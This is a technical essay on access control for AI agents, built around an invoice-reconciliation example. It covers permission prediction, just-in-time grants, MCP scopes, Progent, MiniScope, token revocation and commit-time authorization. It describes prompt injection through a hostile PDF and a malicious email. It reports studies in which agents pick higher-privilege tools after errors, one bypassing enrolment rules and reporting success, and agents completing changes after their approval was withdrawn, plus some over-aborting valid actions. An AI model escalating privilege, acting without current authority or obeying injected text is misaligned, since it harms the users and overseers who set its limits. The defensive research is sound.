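| Read the invoices and the ledger | "Reconcile" means comparing the two | Grant |
| Send email to the auditor | Dana asks for this directly | Grant |
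| Write to the ledger | Reconciling may include corrections | Uncertain |
| Read contract 118 | None | Withhold |

The contract becomes relevant only when the agent finds the price mismatch, so even a better model could not predict from the request whether the task will need it. Suppose Dana makes the same request in April, changing only the month, and every April invoice matches the ledger. Only the March task needs a contract, but nothing in the two requests shows this. A system that sees only the request will therefore predict the same permissions for both, and will either under-grant in March by leaving out contracts or over-grant in April by including them.

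Past experience helps only a little. Suppose one reconciliation in ten turns out to need a contract. An accurate classifier would give contract access a probability of 0.1, which is below all three of Noyan's recommended thresholds, so the system would withhold it. If the threshold were low enough to include it, the agent would hold unused contract access in nine reconciliations out of ten. The grant would also have to cover every contract that might matter, because nothing in the request identifies contract 118.

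The labels in Noyan's test list what each task appears to need from its description, so the test does not measure needs that arise only during the work. Those needs would be in addition to the 21% of tasks that lacked a permission the classifier could in principle have predicted. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) observes that the authority a task requires may change as the agent discovers new subgoals.

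The system could instead predict in stages. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing limited exploration first, then choosing a plan based on what the agent learns. Dana's agent would start with read access to the invoices and the ledger. At minute 10, the system would predict again with the mismatch added to the input.

By then, the agent has also read the hostile PDF. If the second prediction uses the agent's account of what it found, the attacker may influence that prediction. A separate program could compare the invoice amounts with the ledger and report only the supplier's number and the size of the difference. The predictor could then flag a contract with this supplier as possibly relevant without processing any text from the PDF. This works for a price mismatch, which the company can anticipate and describe in a fixed format, but it won't cover every surprise.

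A system that relies on prediction therefore needs a way to handle permissions it has missed. In *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a language model turns the user's request into code, and an ordinary program uses that code to write rules permitting the exact calls the task requires. The system blocks any call that no rule permits. In tests, it blocked all 634 calls that were not part of the user's task. If the model leaves out a legitimate call, the system blocks it and asks the user. In Dana's case, the system would ask at minute 12, when the agent tries to open contract 118.

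## Just-in-time access: asking when the need appears

With just-in-time access, Dana's agent starts without access to contract 118 and asks for it when the price mismatch makes it relevant, so nobody has to predict that need at minute 0. The decision is easier by then, because whoever makes it knows which contract the agent wants and which invoice differs from the ledger. But the agent has to wait for an answer, and some of its requests may come from the hostile PDF.

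### One request, from denial to removal

At minute 12, the cycle runs as follows:

1. The agent tries to read contract 118. The gateway finds no permission for this and blocks the call.
2. The gateway submits a request that names the resource (contract 118), the operation (read) and the task (the March reconciliation).
3. A rule or a person approves or refuses the request.
4. After an approval, the system issues a credential that works only for reading contract 118 in this session.
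5. The agent reads the contract, and the system removes the credential.

The gateway can fill in most of the request itself, because it has the blocked call and the task record. Only the reason has to come from the agent, and a misled agent may give a false one.

The rule in step 3 can be any of those described so far. For example, it could approve the request if a chain of links connects the agent to the contract through Dana and invoice 307.

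### An identity that carries no authority

The agent has to prove its identity before it can request access, which creates a bootstrap problem. It needs a credential to make its first request, but if that credential also opens the invoices and the ledger, the agent has standing permissions from the start.

The solution is to separate identity from authority. The agent's first credential identifies it and lets it submit requests, but gives it no access to company data. In an October 2026 guide to its Foundry platform, Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity for each production agent that needs its own audit trail, so a company can investigate or revoke one agent without affecting the others. The hosting platform can supply this identity, so the agent's code doesn't need to contain a password. Administrators then assign permissions separately.

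Microsoft warns that removing stored passwords does not by itself create least privilege. Its example is an invoice review agent that may read one approved invoice at a time, up to 20 per run, but may not list, overwrite or delete files. The agent's identity still has a standing role that lets it read from one storage container. A company that wanted pure just-in-time access would remove that role too and grant it on request.

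### Asking for more scopes in OAuth and the Model Context Protocol

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act on a user's account without learning the password. An authorization server gives the program an access token, which carries one or more scopes. A scope is a named permission such as "files:read".

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents find and call tools, builds on OAuth. Its *Authorization* specification (2026), in the version of 28 July, describes how a program can obtain more scopes while it runs. Suppose one MCP server gives Dana's agent access to invoices, contracts, the ledger and email:

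1. The agent's software calls the contract tool with a token that carries only "invoices:read".
2. The server replies with an "insufficient scope" error and lists the scopes the call needs, here "contracts:read".
3. The software adds these to the scopes it has already requested and asks the authorization server for a new token with the whole set.
4. The authorization server consults the user if necessary and issues the token.
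5. The software retries the call, and gives up after a few failures.

The server should list every missing scope in one reply, so that the user doesn't face several prompts for one operation. It may also choose the scopes based on the call's arguments, so in principle the legal department could define a scope for contract 118 alone. But a server that offers only "contracts:read" gives the agent access to the whole archive.

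Step 3 keeps the old scopes because the agent would otherwise lose access it still needs. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a test in which MCP's own example software dropped earlier scopes when it requested new ones and got stuck in a loop. The current rule prevents the loop, but scopes accumulate because the procedure has no step for giving them back. By minute 30, the agent's token would cover contracts, ledger changes and email, although no single step needs all three.

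A scope also doesn't show whether the user still wants the action. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, describes an agent that deletes a production database using a scope the user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid, and MCP has no standard way for the server to require a person to confirm first. For OAuth more generally, *OAuth 2.0 step-up authorization challenge proto* (Lombardo, Babeanu and colleagues, 2025) proposed extending the server's reply so that it could request more details about the delegation, but the draft expired in January 2026.

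Authorization is optional in MCP, and the procedure applies to servers reached over the web. Tools that run as local processes should instead take their credentials from their environment, so a company that wants the same procedure for them has to build it separately.

### Settling a choice or enlarging the grant

An agent can use some new resources without a new approval. As Zhou and Zhang's example of Alice and Bob showed, evidence is enough to decide between options the grant already covers, but only someone with the authority to expand the grant can add new ones.

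Whether the agent needs new approval at minute 12 depends on how the grant is worded. Suppose the legal department has agreed that Dana's grant covers "the contract of any supplier whose invoice differs from the ledger". The agent can then read the contract of the supplier whose invoice doesn't match, without further approval. If the grant covers only invoices and the ledger, reading the same contract requires a larger grant. A company can therefore reduce requests by writing grants that cover common detours, provided it can describe them precisely.

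Zhou and Zhang warn that restricting the form of an answer doesn't make it safe. Suppose a workflow requires a "yes" or "no" on whether a draft is approved for release. An attacker can't insert instructions into the answer, but a "yes" can still send confidential data outside the company. So the system has to check that whoever answered had the authority to approve the release.

### Progent: approval for every expansion

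Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, enforce this boundary with a mathematical comparison. A policy P is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and A(P) is the set of all calls that it allows. As the agent learns more, a language model proposes a new policy P′. Progent then applies one of two rules:

- If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. This is a narrowing, and it takes effect immediately.
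- Otherwise, the new policy allows at least one additional call. This is an expansion, and it takes effect only after approval.

An SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas, makes the comparison, so the classification does not depend on a language model's judgment. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can shrink but not grow.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack, an expansion that needs approval. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and Progent automatically narrows the posting rule to allow only that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If this misleads the model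 into asking for permission to send email, Progent classifies the change as an expansion and waits for approval.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, while agents completed about as many ordinary tasks. On ASB, another set of simulated attacks, it reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so they provide little evidence about the value of approval. Most of the reduction came from the policy written from the user's request, which cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any later updates. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

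Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of policy updates were expansions, which suggests that approval would rarely interrupt the user. That figure is probably too low for Dana's task. On AgentDojo, they allowed non-sensitive read tools from the start, so many discoveries needed no request, whereas contract 118 is confidential. Many of the test tasks also had goals clear enough for the first policy to cover most of the work.

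Automatic narrowing can also restrict the agent to the wrong option. Suppose Dana's policy allows email to any address, and the PDF misleads the model into restricting email to the attacker's address. The new policy allows fewer calls, so Progent would apply it without approval. The attacker gains no new access, but the agent can still email the attacker and can no longer email the auditor.

### MiniScope: permissions for a session

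Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built a complete request cycle for services such as Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. The agent begins with no permissions and submits a plan of the tool calls it wants to make. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan, taking into account those the user has already granted, and asks the user about any that are missing. The user has four choices:

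| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Allow once | The permission covers the current operation |
| Allow this session | The permission lasts until the session ends |
| Always allow | The permission also applies to future sessions |
| Don't allow | The agent does not get the permission |

The agent receives only a session token, while MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials. When the agent calls a tool, MiniScope checks the permissions linked to the token and, if they allow the call, forwards it with the real credentials. A misled agent therefore cannot take the user's real credentials and use them elsewhere.

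Finding the smallest set of scopes takes some calculation because services often offer several ways to authorise the same operation. Google Calendar does so for 24 of its 37 operations. MiniScope treats the choice as an optimisation problem that penalises a scope more heavily the more operations it allows. When Zhu and colleagues gave the choice to language models instead, proprietary models found the best set in 70% to 83% of cases and open ones in 20% to 34%. But Xu points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best set is unique. If two sets tie, the user sees a request for only one of them.

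In another example, a user asks the agent to answer an email about an event, and MiniScope requests permission to read Gmail. The email contains a malicious instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope requests permission to send and delete messages. The user notices and refuses, which blocks the reply as well as the deletion because a single request covered both. Separate requests would let the user approve only the reply, but would add another prompt.

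MiniScope does not protect against misuse of a scope the user has already granted. If Dana chooses "Allow this session" for a scope that covers all contracts, the agent can read any of them until minute 40.

### Looking for a plan within the grant

Zhou and Zhang turn their advice to look first for a plan within the existing permissions into a formal condition. Let Π_q(g) be the candidate plans that achieve goal g at quality q or better. Let A(π) be the permissions that plan π requires, and G the permissions in the current grant. The agent looks for a plan such that:

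π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

If several plans qualify, the agent should compare how much data each one uses or discloses, what it costs to run and how much effort it requires from the user. If none qualifies, the agent can request a specific addition to the grant, propose a more limited result or ask the user to clarify the task.

Dana's agent should first look for an explanation in the invoices and the ledger, since the supplier may have added a delivery charge or billed for an extra item. If that fails, the agent could report the mismatch as unexplained. Whether this is good enough depends on q, the quality standard for the task. Dana asked for a reconciliation, which includes explaining differences, so the report would fall short and the agent has a reason to request the contract. If the difference were two euros, Dana might prefer the incomplete report to a delay. Users seldom state the standard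 they want, and an agent that sets it too high will ask for more access than the user thinks worthwhile.

### Agents that choose more privilege than they need

The planning condition assumes that an agent prefers the plan with less access. In June 2026, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues) tested this assumption on 11 language models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each of the six could complete the task alone. The first call to each lower-privilege tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but the second succeeded. The higher-privilege tools worked on the first call.

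A scenario counted as a violation if the agent used a higher-privilege tool within five turns, before it had tried all three lower-privilege ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

Tool failures had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. In one case with a smaller model, the user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The normal enrolment tool reported a temporary fault and suggested trying again. The agent instead used an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules, then reported success.

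Yang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Training to refuse harmful requests.** The violation rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in another, although both became much better at refusing harmful tasks.
- **Instructions in the prompt.** Telling the agent to prefer lower privileges and to retry before escalating reduced violations, but the effect weakened after tools failed.
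- **Training on tool choice.** Practice in scenarios that rewarded the use of lower-privilege tools reduced the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27.0%, with little change in its general abilities.

A lower-privilege tool was always sufficient in the test, so it could not measure whether an agent asks for more access when it needs it. Xu notes that the reviewers also discarded scenarios in which it was unclear which tool had more privilege. The results still matter for just-in-time access because a denial is another kind of failure, and an agent that cannot open contract 118 may respond by requesting the whole legal archive. MCP partly guards against this because the server specifies which scopes a call needs. But if the agent calls a tool that exports every contract, the server will correctly specify the scope needed to export them all.

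### Showing the planner what privilege costs

In October 2026, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa proposed giving agents a reason to hold less. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, an agent has a small baseline of free permissions and can borrow others within limits set by its owner. Borrowed permissions use up a budget that refills over time, and the agent sees the price of each option before it chooses. It can return a permission early to save budget. The price per minute is:

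s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w measures the power of one borrowed permission, for instance 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Each h starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for sending data out or changing something. In this example, s is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are, and the system always refuses the third.

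In the worked example, a coding assistant must fix a program in a public repository. Permission to read the code costs 1.5 units per minute, and permission to read and write costs 12. The assistant reads for six minutes, borrows write access for another six, then returns both permissions, for a total of 93 units. Holding both for 20 minutes would have cost 240.

In a second task, a planted instruction makes the assistant request private repositories one after another. It gets access to eight, and the remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The system combines the next 22 requests into one question for the owner. That question looks suspicious because the task only involves summarising public reports. The budget limits how much private code the assistant can read, but the ban on the forbidden combination prevents publication.

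The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested whether language models respond sensibly to such prices. The models might ignore the prices, or save budget by doing the task badly. The proposed ban would also interfere with Dana's job. The invoices are untrusted input and the ledger is sensitive, so the system would stop the agent from emailing the auditor in the same session, and perhaps from correcting the ledger. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this kind of conflict and suggest that the owner approve an exception for each use, or that a trusted process pass a cleaned result to a separate session.

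### Delay, approval fatigue and leftover grants

Each request that needs a person's approval stops part of the work until that person answers. If the legal department takes an hour to answer, a forty-minute job takes at least an hour and a half unless the agent can do other work while it waits. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and grouping related operations into one request. Both reduce waiting, but a group that is too broad grants the excess permissions that just-in-time access is meant to avoid.

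People who receive many requests may also stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Zhu and colleagues describe four practices in existing products: asking before every call, asking only before risky ones, asking once when the user connects a service, and not asking at all. In their simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope's confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. That is less often than asking for each operation separately, but still frequent for someone who uses an agent all day.

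Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that the users were careless. Parkinson and colleagues propose to study the share of harmful requests that people approve, which would be a better measure. They also recommend that the prompt show facts the system recorded, such as the task and the exact resource, rather than the agent's own explanation.

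A company can reduce the number of prompts by approving some requests automatically. Fixed rules work for cases the company can describe in advance, and Progent lets users set them for individual tools. For other cases, a classifier, often a language model, can judge whether a request fits the task. Text that misleads the agent may also mislead the classifier, which is a known weakness of this approach.

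Finally, temporary permissions can become permanent if nobody removes them. A user tired of prompts can choose "Always allow" in MiniScope, and the permission then remains until someone deletes it. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore distinguishes making each decision correctly from maintaining least privilege over an agent's lifetime. Each request may deserve approval when the agent makes it, yet after a year the agent can still hold permissions from a hundred finished tasks.

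### Minutes 10 to 20

Suppose Dana's grant covers the invoices, the ledger and email to the auditor. A reviewer in the legal department approves or denies requests for access to contracts, and a fixed rule blocks email to any address outside the grant.

| Minute | Event | Change in permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A separate program records that the price on invoice 307 differs from the ledger | None |
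| 11 | The agent looks for an explanation in the invoices and the ledger and finds none | None |
| 12 | The agent tries to open contract 118, and the gateway sends a request to the reviewer | None |
| 14 | The reviewer approves | The agent may read contract 118 once |
| 15 | The agent reads the contract, which refers to a separate price schedule | The permission ends |
| 16 | The agent requests the schedule | None |
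| 17 | Following the PDF, the agent requests permission to email an outside address | None; the rule refuses |
| 19 | The reviewer approves the schedule, and the agent reads it once | The permission begins and ends |

The reviewer sees the invoice number, the size of the difference and the name of the contract, all taken from the company's own systems rather than from the agent's account of why it needs the contract. The rule blocks the outside address automatically, so the reviewer has two requests to consider instead of three.

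The agent spends five of the ten minutes waiting, including three for the price schedule. If the reviewer had approved "contract 118 and its price schedule" at minute 14, the agent would have finished sooner with hardly any more access. A very narrow grant is efficient only if whoever issues it knows how the company stores its documents.

If the supplier had misstated the price on purpose, even a careful reviewer would approve the request for the contract, because the mismatch would be real.

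## Expiry, revocation and actions that outlast their approval

The permission to read contract 118 ended on its own because it covered a single read. Permission to correct the ledger is harder to limit this way because Dana's agent may need to make several corrections over ten minutes. An expiry time ends a permission even if everyone has forgotten about it, but if the manager changes their mind halfway through, they have to revoke the permission, which means withdrawing it before it expires.

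### What time limits save

A rough measure of exposure is the permission-minute, which is one permission held for one minute. Suppose the job has four ten-minute stages, each needing one permission: reading the invoices and the ledger, reading the contract, writing to the ledger, and emailing the auditor. If the agent holds all four permissions for the whole job, the total is 4 × 40 = 160 permission-minutes. If it holds each permission only during the stage that needs it, the total is 4 × 10 = 40.

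This measure counts a minute of reading the same as a minute of sending email, and it doesn't account for when the agent holds each permission. In Dana's case the timing matters more than the total, because the agent can't send email while it reads the hostile PDF. But the PDF's text is still in the model's context when the email grant begins at minute 30, so the time limit only delays an attack by email.

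Short grants can also expire before delayed work is finished. If the contract store is down for nine minutes of a ten-minute grant, the agent has one minute left to read the contract and may have to request another grant.

### Time limits in the four models

*TRBAC* (Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari, 2001) adds schedules to roles. An administrator enables a role at certain times, and users can activate it only then. In one example, part-time staff can use their role on working days between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Triggers can link roles, for instance by enabling the night nurse's role whenever the night doctor's role is enabled. If instructions to enable and disable a role have equal priority, the instruction to disable it takes precedence. A security officer can also override the schedule at any time, for everyone or for a single user.

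Schedules suit work shifts better than tasks, since nobody knows in advance that the agent will reach the ledger at minute 20. Joshi, Bertino and colleagues (2001), in *Generalized Temporal Role Based Access Control Model (GTRBAC) Part I*, therefore also limit how long a role can stay active. One limit applies to each activation and another to the total active time. Dana's agent could have "ledger editor" active for up to ten minutes at a time and twenty minutes overall, whenever it starts.

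In ABAC, rules can use the current time as an attribute. Oso's *Time-based Checks* describes a role assignment with an expiry time, which a rule compares with the current time on every request. The time should come from the decision point's clock, because an agent that supplied it could extend its own access.

A ReBAC system can store an expiry time on a link. AuthZed's *Writing Relationships that Expire* describes how SpiceDB, an open-source relationship database, does this. Earlier versions used a condition attached to the link, and the program making the request had to supply the current time. SpiceDB now uses its own clock, and an expired link stops counting at once, even if the database doesn't delete it until a day later. The conditions that OpenFGA attaches to links can serve the same purpose. Expiry also avoids the delay that Zanzibar's consistency tokens address, because every copy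 of the link already includes its end time.

With just-in-time access, the token usually contains the time limit. A common token format can record when the issuer created the token, when it becomes valid and when it expires. A service can check these times against its own clock without contacting the issuer.

| Model | Where the time limit is | What has to change at minute 25 |
|---|---|---|
| RBAC | The role's schedule or activation limit | Someone disables "ledger editor" for this agent |
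| ABAC | An expiry time among the approval's attributes | Someone marks the approval as withdrawn |
| ReBAC | The link between the task and the ledger entry | Someone deletes the link |
| Just-in-time access | The token | Every service that accepts the token has to learn of the withdrawal |

In the first three rows, the change takes effect at the next check if the decision point uses current records. But a token is a copy of an earlier decision, so it stays the same when the manager changes.

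### Ten minutes of stale authority

Suppose the agent receives a 15-minute token for ledger changes at minute 20, and the manager withdraws approval at minute 25. If the ledger checks only the token's signature and expiry time, it will accept corrections for another ten minutes, until the token expires at minute 35, unless someone rechecks the approval.

A shorter lifetime reduces this period. With five-minute tokens, the agent could keep writing for at most about five minutes after a withdrawal, but it would need eight tokens to cover a forty-minute job instead of three. Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for the number of operations that can slip through:

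rate of operations × (token lifetime + time for the withdrawal to spread)

An agent that makes six corrections a minute, with a 15-minute token and a one-minute delay, could make up to 6 × 16 = 96 corrections after losing its authority. The same token might be acceptable for an agent that makes one correction an hour.

*AIP* (2026), a protocol for verifying delegation between agents, relies on tokens that last less than an hour and leaves revocation to its next version. A token issued at minute 0 could remain valid for Dana's whole job. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers tokens that last about five minutes, but favors an online check in most cases because tokens that services verify offline are extremely hard to revoke. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes for its office services and found that they made the services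 less reliable without eliminating the risk.

### Token introspection

Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, defines a way for a service to check a token with the authorization server. For Dana's agent it would work as follows:

1. The agent sends a correction and its token to the ledger.
2. The ledger sends the token to the authorization server.
3. The server checks that it issued the token, that the token is within its valid period, and that nobody has revoked it.
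4. The server replies that the token is active, perhaps with its scopes and expiry time, or that it is inactive. It should not explain why a token is inactive.
5. The ledger continues with the correction or refuses it.

At minute 26 the reply would be "inactive", nine minutes before the token expires, but only if the manager's withdrawal also revokes the token. As with roles, withdrawal is more precise if ledger writing has its own token.

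Introspection adds a network request to every call, so services can store the replies to save time. If the ledger stores a reply for two minutes and last checked at minute 24, it will accept the token until minute 26. Richer leaves the storage time to each service and notes that highly sensitive services can store nothing. Storing nothing suits ledger writes, since the agent makes few of them and each one matters.

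### Shared revocation signals

The authorization server can send services a message when something changes, without waiting for them to ask. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation approved three final specifications for such messages (OpenID Foundation, 2025). *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events, which can concern "human or robotic users". A "session revoked" event ends a whole session. A "token claims change" event gives new values for facts in a token, such as a changed role.

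The manager's withdrawal fits the second event better, because Dana's agent should lose write access to the ledger but still finish the summary. However, support for that event may be less common. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026), a draft that sets minimum features for compatible products, covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in a device's compliance.

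Microsoft has made signals of this kind generally available since January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, the aim is a response in near real time, but a signal can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, and changes to access policies and group membership can take up to a day. For Dana's job, a 15-minute delay after minute 25 means the signal arrives at minute 40, when the agent has finished. Events such as disabling an account or changing a password trigger these signals, but withdrawing approval for one part of a task does not.

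Signals also allow tokens to last longer. Microsoft's default is one hour, but a token can last up to 28 hours in sessions that use signals, because an event can end access before the token expires. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. If the network loses a signal, or a service doesn't support the relevant event, a long-lived token leaves more time for misuse. An agent's token should still expire soon after its task is due to end.

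### Checking at the moment of the write

Even an instant signal can arrive after the ledger's check but before the write. For example, the ledger checks the correction at minute 24 and posts it at minute 26. Usage control would keep checking between those times, but the last check has to happen at the same time as the write.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this requirement commit-time authorization. To commit an action means to make its effect durable, for instance by saving a correction or sending an email. At that moment, at least one complete and current justification must cover the exact action. A justification has up to five parts:

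| Part | What it establishes | For a correction to Dana's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | An approval for this exact action is in force | The manager approved changing entry 52 from €900 to €870 |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | Entry 52 is still at version 7, the version the manager saw |
| Dependencies | Everything that had to come first is complete | The program that compares the invoices has finished |
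| Binding | The request matches the approved action | The request changes entry 52 to €870 and nothing else |
| Eligibility | The route to the action is still open | Nobody has cancelled the agent's session |

A grant and a binding are always necessary. The company's policy specifies which of the other parts an action needs.

Let C be the set of justifications available for action c, and σ the state of the company's records at the moment of the write. The ledger may make the change only if:

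there is a J in C such that Valid(J, c, σ)

J is valid if each part comes from an issuer that the policy trusts for that part, all parts carry J's identifier, and every required condition in the table holds in state σ. One valid justification is enough, so if the manager withdraws an approval but the financial controller has separately approved the same correction, the ledger can still accept the correction.

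### Why approvals must not be pooled

The shared identifier prevents a subtle error. Suppose entry 52 is now at version 8, and the records contain two approvals:

| Approval | Given for | Still in force? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Version 7 | Yes |
| 4 | Version 8 | No, the manager withdrew it |

A program that checks each part separately looks for an approval in force and finds number 3. It then looks for a premise that matches the current version and finds the one from number 4. Both results are correct, so the program permits the write, even though no approval for version 8 is in force. The manager approved a change to the old version, then approved a change to the new one and withdrew that second approval.

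Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling. The correct rule requires a single approval to satisfy every part, but the faulty program lets different approvals satisfy different parts. An ordinary programming mistake can create this flaw, and an attacker can exploit it without forging anything.

Pooling appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, so it is unclear how often it happens in practice. In one test with the agent-building framework LangChain, the monitor rejected a pooled request, but the same request went through when Santos-Grueiro removed the check on identifiers.

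### Seventeen flaws in agent products

Mismatches between approvals and actions are already a practical problem. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about since-fixed flaws in three agent products, OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12 cases, the approval did not cover what the product did, although nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after a change that should have ended it.

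| | What the user or policy had approved | What the product then ran |
|---|---|---|
| Not covered | A command in one directory | The same command in another directory |
| | A command shown on screen | The command with hidden arguments |
| | A plugin at one fixed version | Newer code from a branch with the same name |
| Survived a change | A script | The script after someone had rewritten it |
| | A queued action | The action after the policy had become stricter |

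Faster revocation would not have helped in the 12 cases, since nobody had withdrawn anything. It would have helped little in the other five, because in four of them the approval was still in force but the script, file path or setting it referred to had changed. A company that works only on token lifetimes and signals would therefore miss most of these flaws.

The advisories don't show how common such flaws are. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro excluded four others because their classification was debatable. But other software can have the same weakness. In the tested versions, neither LangChain's approval feature nor the OpenHands development kit for coding agents rereads the approval or outside records when an approved call runs.

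### Whether agents notice that they have lost approval

An agent could in principle stop by itself when its authority ends. Santos-Grueiro tested this on five models, using 18 tasks on simulated services. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the researcher's software withdrew the approval or changed a fact the approval depended on.

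The agent received no signal, received a notice with its next result, or had a tool for checking the current status. Each task was tested with two different changes, for a total of 36 runs per model and condition. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorized action, on services that did not check authority themselves.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
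|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5's figures have smaller denominators because Anthropic's API refused 107 of its 288 runs across the study, under a cybersecurity rule that also blocks harmless work. The API refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the answered runs are not a random sample, and the figures are hard to compare with the other models'.

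The "no signal" column overstates how careless the agents were. In 22 of the 36 runs, their tools could not reveal the change, so any completion would be unauthorized. The other 14 are a fairer test because the agent could have discovered the change by rereading the records. Even in those runs, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 8 without authority, Claude Sonnet 5.5 9 and Gemma 13.

A notice worked well for the three most capable models. Qwen often sent its write together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive, and this accounts for 12 of its 15 failures. The status tool helped only when the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 12 and Qwen in none.

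In a separate test, agents made the opposite error and aborted valid actions. They had to commit or abort an action after receiving a result indicating whether its justification was still valid. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4 of 215 invalid actions but aborted all 54 valid ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 committed no invalid actions but aborted 32 of the 54 valid ones. Agents could not check again, which may have encouraged caution.

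### Successful tasks without authority

A benchmark can reward an agent for an unauthorized change. τ-bench tests agents on customer service tasks and scores them by comparing the final database with the expected one. Santos-Grueiro took three of its tasks, an address change, a return and a cancellation, and added an approval that the customer could revoke. When the approval ended just before the first change, Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each made the change in all three runs, and τ-bench gave them full credit. A service that checked the approval in the same step as the write blocked every such change.

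In the OpenHands test, agents had to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it. In some runs, after the agent had read the approval for the production site, the release service withdrew it. When only the code version was checked, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published to production without approval in all 12 runs. When the approval was checked too, they published to production in none of 12 runs. In 11 of these they published to a test site for which they had separate approval, and in the other they stopped.

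This is encouraging, because a late refusal doesn't have to waste the whole job. But the instructions named the test site as the fallback, and Dana's agent might not have such an obvious alternative. The two smaller models rarely got as far as publishing, so we can learn little about revocation from their results.

Better models alone can't solve the problem. In the LangChain tests, the owner changed the approval or the record while the agent waited for permission, and LangChain then ran the approved call without giving the model another turn. All 28 writes in this situation lacked authority. In matched runs, Santos-Grueiro added a check just before LangChain ran the tool, and the check blocked all 28.

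Strict checks can also refuse actions that a company wants to allow. All five models grouped two writes to the same record, and both writes were approved for version 7. The first write created version 8, so the service refused the second. If Dana's manager approves two corrections to one entry, the approval should either cover both as a single action or name the fields that must stay the same.

### Single-use reservations

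The check and the write are easy to combine if the ledger also stores the approvals. Often a separate service holds them, and the manager can withdraw one just after the ledger has looked it up. Santos-Grueiro tested several protections on a pair of simulated services, one for approvals and one for support tickets:

| Protection | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
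|---|---|---|
| None | Change made | Change made |
| Check the ticket's version during the write | Change made | Change made |
| Reread the approval before the write | Refused | Change made |
| Single-use reservation | Refused | Refused |

Each combination had the same result in all 15 runs. For Dana's correction, a reservation would work like this:

1. The approval service checks the complete justification.
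2. It issues a reservation that names the exact correction, the entry's version, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
3. The ledger checks the reservation, makes the correction and records the number as used, all in one step that either succeeds or fails as a whole.

The reservation is itself a very short-lived grant, so it can remain usable after the approval is withdrawn. If it lasts for τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the ledger can use it for at most τ + 2ε after issue. The approval service's clock may be ahead by ε, which sets the expiry time ε too late, and the ledger's clock may be behind by ε, which delays expiry by another ε.

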